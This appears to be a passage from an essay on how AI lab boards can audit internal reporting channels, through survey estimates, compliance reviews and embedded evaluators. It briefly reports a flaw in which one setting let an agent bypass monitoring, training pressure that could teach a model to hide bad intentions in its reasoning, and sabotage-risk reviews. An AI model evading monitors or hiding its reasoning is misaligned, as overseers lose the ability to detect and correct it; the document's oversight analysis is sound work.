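A board can test the channel by sending its own report through it. *Paper Versus Practice* (Soltes, 2020) offers some precedent, using a field study to investigate how companies' hotlines work in practice. At a lab, a board member could arrange for someone to report that an evaluation used the wrong model, after checking that the claim is false but plausible. The board would learn how quickly a person read the report, whether an expert saw it, and whether anyone tried to identify the author. The test report should not accuse a real employee or arrive just before a release, when it could take engineers away from a real problem. This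 method tests only how the lab handles reports, not whether frightened staff would send one.

### Estimating how many concerns are missing

A lab has to ask people to find out whether they stayed silent about a safety problem. It can use an anonymous survey to ask whether they saw one in the past year, whether they told anyone and, if so, whom.

Suppose 1,800 of the lab's 3,000 staff answer. Ninety of them (5%) say they saw a problem. Of these, 54 told someone and 36 told nobody. If the rest of the staff are similar, 150 people saw a problem; 90 reported it and 60 told nobody. But the lab's records, including concerns that managers logged, contain only 60 reports.

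missing share = 1 − (reports received / people who saw a problem) = 1 − 60/150 = 60%

Of the 90 concerns missing from the records, 60 were never reported. The other 30 were reported but not recorded, perhaps because a manager didn't pass them on. An anonymous channel might help with the 60, but for the 30 the lab needs to get managers to record what they hear.

The estimate depends on who answers. The missing share is 33% if none of the 1,200 people who did not answer the survey saw a problem, and 71% if they saw problems at twice the rate of those who answered. Staff who distrust the company may be the least likely to respond, and garbling the answers could reassure some of them.

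The survey also measures how many people stay silent, while the board mostly cares about how many problems go unreported. If three people see each problem and each person has a 40% chance of staying silent, the share of problems that nobody reports could be anywhere from 6% (0.4³, if they decide independently) to 40% (if they all act alike). Asking respondents how many colleagues knew about the problem would help narrow this range.

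Respondents will also disagree about what counts as a safety problem. Asking separately about broken rules, unexpected dangers and disagreements over risk would make the answers easier to interpret. Someone who lost an argument about a release has already reported the concern and so belongs in a different category from someone who kept quiet about a skipped test.

### What labs have disclosed

AIWI also has a level 0, below the two transparency levels described earlier. It requires little more than saying that a policy exists, promising not to retaliate and giving a contact address. Level 2, which no AI company had reached, covers the number of reports as well as measures such as retaliation complaints, reporters' satisfaction and surveys of staff trust.

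Companies in other industries often publish figures on their channels. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases, mostly in their annual reports. Labs have a better reason than most companies to withhold details, because a published case about one biological-weapons test could identify the reporter to colleagues. They could still publish totals covering several years and give the details to the board.

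Anthropic has committed to monitoring compliance with its reporting policy and to internal and external reviews, though AIWI had no details of what the company measures. The closest thing to a usage figure from a frontier lab appears to be a sentence in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR was reviewing Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4 model was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage, and asked whether any employees had blown the whistle about that argument or the documents behind it. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of noncompliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy related to sabotage risks or the measures against them.

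That answer is narrower than the question, because an employee could have complained that a document was misleading without alleging a breach of the policy. A count of zero on such a narrow subject is also almost meaningless by itself. If a fifth of the safety reports at the 3,000-person lab in the earlier example were about sabotage, a working channel would receive no sabotage reports in 82% of years.

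### Private interviews and compliance reviews

METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. To avoid relying only on management's answers, it then asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic invited volunteers through Slack and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By the time METR published its review, it had interviewed only one person, whose account was broadly consistent with the company's.

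One interview is very little evidence. Suppose 12 of a lab's 400 staff know about a problem. If a reviewer interviews 20 people at random, the reviewer has a 46% chance of interviewing at least one of them. If each of the 12 would mention the problem only half the time, the chance of hearing about it falls to about 26%. Choosing people from the teams that run safety tests would improve the odds. Relying on volunteers could make them worse, since frightened employees may not come forward.

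Detailed questions can help even when nobody has complained, because employees can report only the mistakes they notice. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Such pressure matters because it could teach a model to hide bad intentions. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

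Interviews can also be part of a compliance review, in which an outside organization checks whether a lab follows its own safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes several versions. The most basic uses sources such as organization charts and board minutes, which reveal little about how staff behave. More thorough versions add staff interviews, and the most thorough also use internal messages, meetings and system logs.

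Employees may hold back from reviewers for the same reasons they avoid a hotline. Homewood and colleagues suggest encouraging them to talk through private interviews, anonymous surveys and a clear explanation of what staff are allowed to share. Reviewers may also have reasons to be lenient, particularly if they want the lab to hire them again.

Compliance reviews are best at finding broken rules. Homewood and colleagues distinguish them from reviews of whether a framework is good enough. A lab could pass a compliance review even if many of its researchers thought its rules allowed too much risk.

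### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside a lab with access much like an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes an early trial in which one METR employee spent three weeks testing Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents. Among other flaws, the trial found that changing a single setting relabelled an agent's activity and let it bypass monitoring entirely. METR said some of the vulnerabilities would have been very hard to spot without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

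METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face breach. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving evaluators the same access as the lab's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers, and having them present continuously.

A board could use evaluators' findings to check the reporting channel. If evaluators find ten flaws and staff had already reported four of them, this suggests that staff report roughly 40% of the lab's flaws, although with only ten examples the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. The estimate may also be too high, because obvious flaws are easier for both staff and evaluators to find. For each of the other six flaws, the evaluators could ask whether anyone had noticed it. If someone had,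 the lab has a reporting problem, and if no one had, it needs better testing.

Charnock and colleagues recommend assessing agent monitoring, agents' permissions and model alignment first, not reporting channels. But evaluators who talk to staff every day may hear about other problems. Charnock and colleagues list this as a difficulty for labs, since employees might reveal out-of-scope information, "including concerns they have not raised with management". For a board, those concerns could be among the most valuable things an evaluator hears. The agreement should specify what the evaluator may do with them and protect the employee who shared them. Otherwise staff may avoid evaluators, especially at OpenAI, where two of the researchers dismissed in October said the company had objected to their contact with outside safety groups.

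Evaluators may also be unable to publish everything they learn. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared private information about their AI agents. Each could withdraw silently before approving the release of its information, and METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies affected how hard it pushed back on redactions. A lack of criticism in such a report is therefore weak evidence that a lab has no problem.

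Newer arrangements are somewhat stronger. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six METR staff employee-like access. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes agreements with four organizations, including METR. They can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

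If evaluators find something urgent, a public report may come too late. Charnock and colleagues recommend that one senior safety employee be responsible for responding to findings, and that serious or unresolved concerns go to the board or another oversight body. They suggest evaluators should eventually be able to go to a government agency when those routes fail. They also want evaluators' agreements to preserve any whistleblowing rights they have, since an evaluator whose warning the lab ignores is in much the same position as an employee whose warning is ignored.
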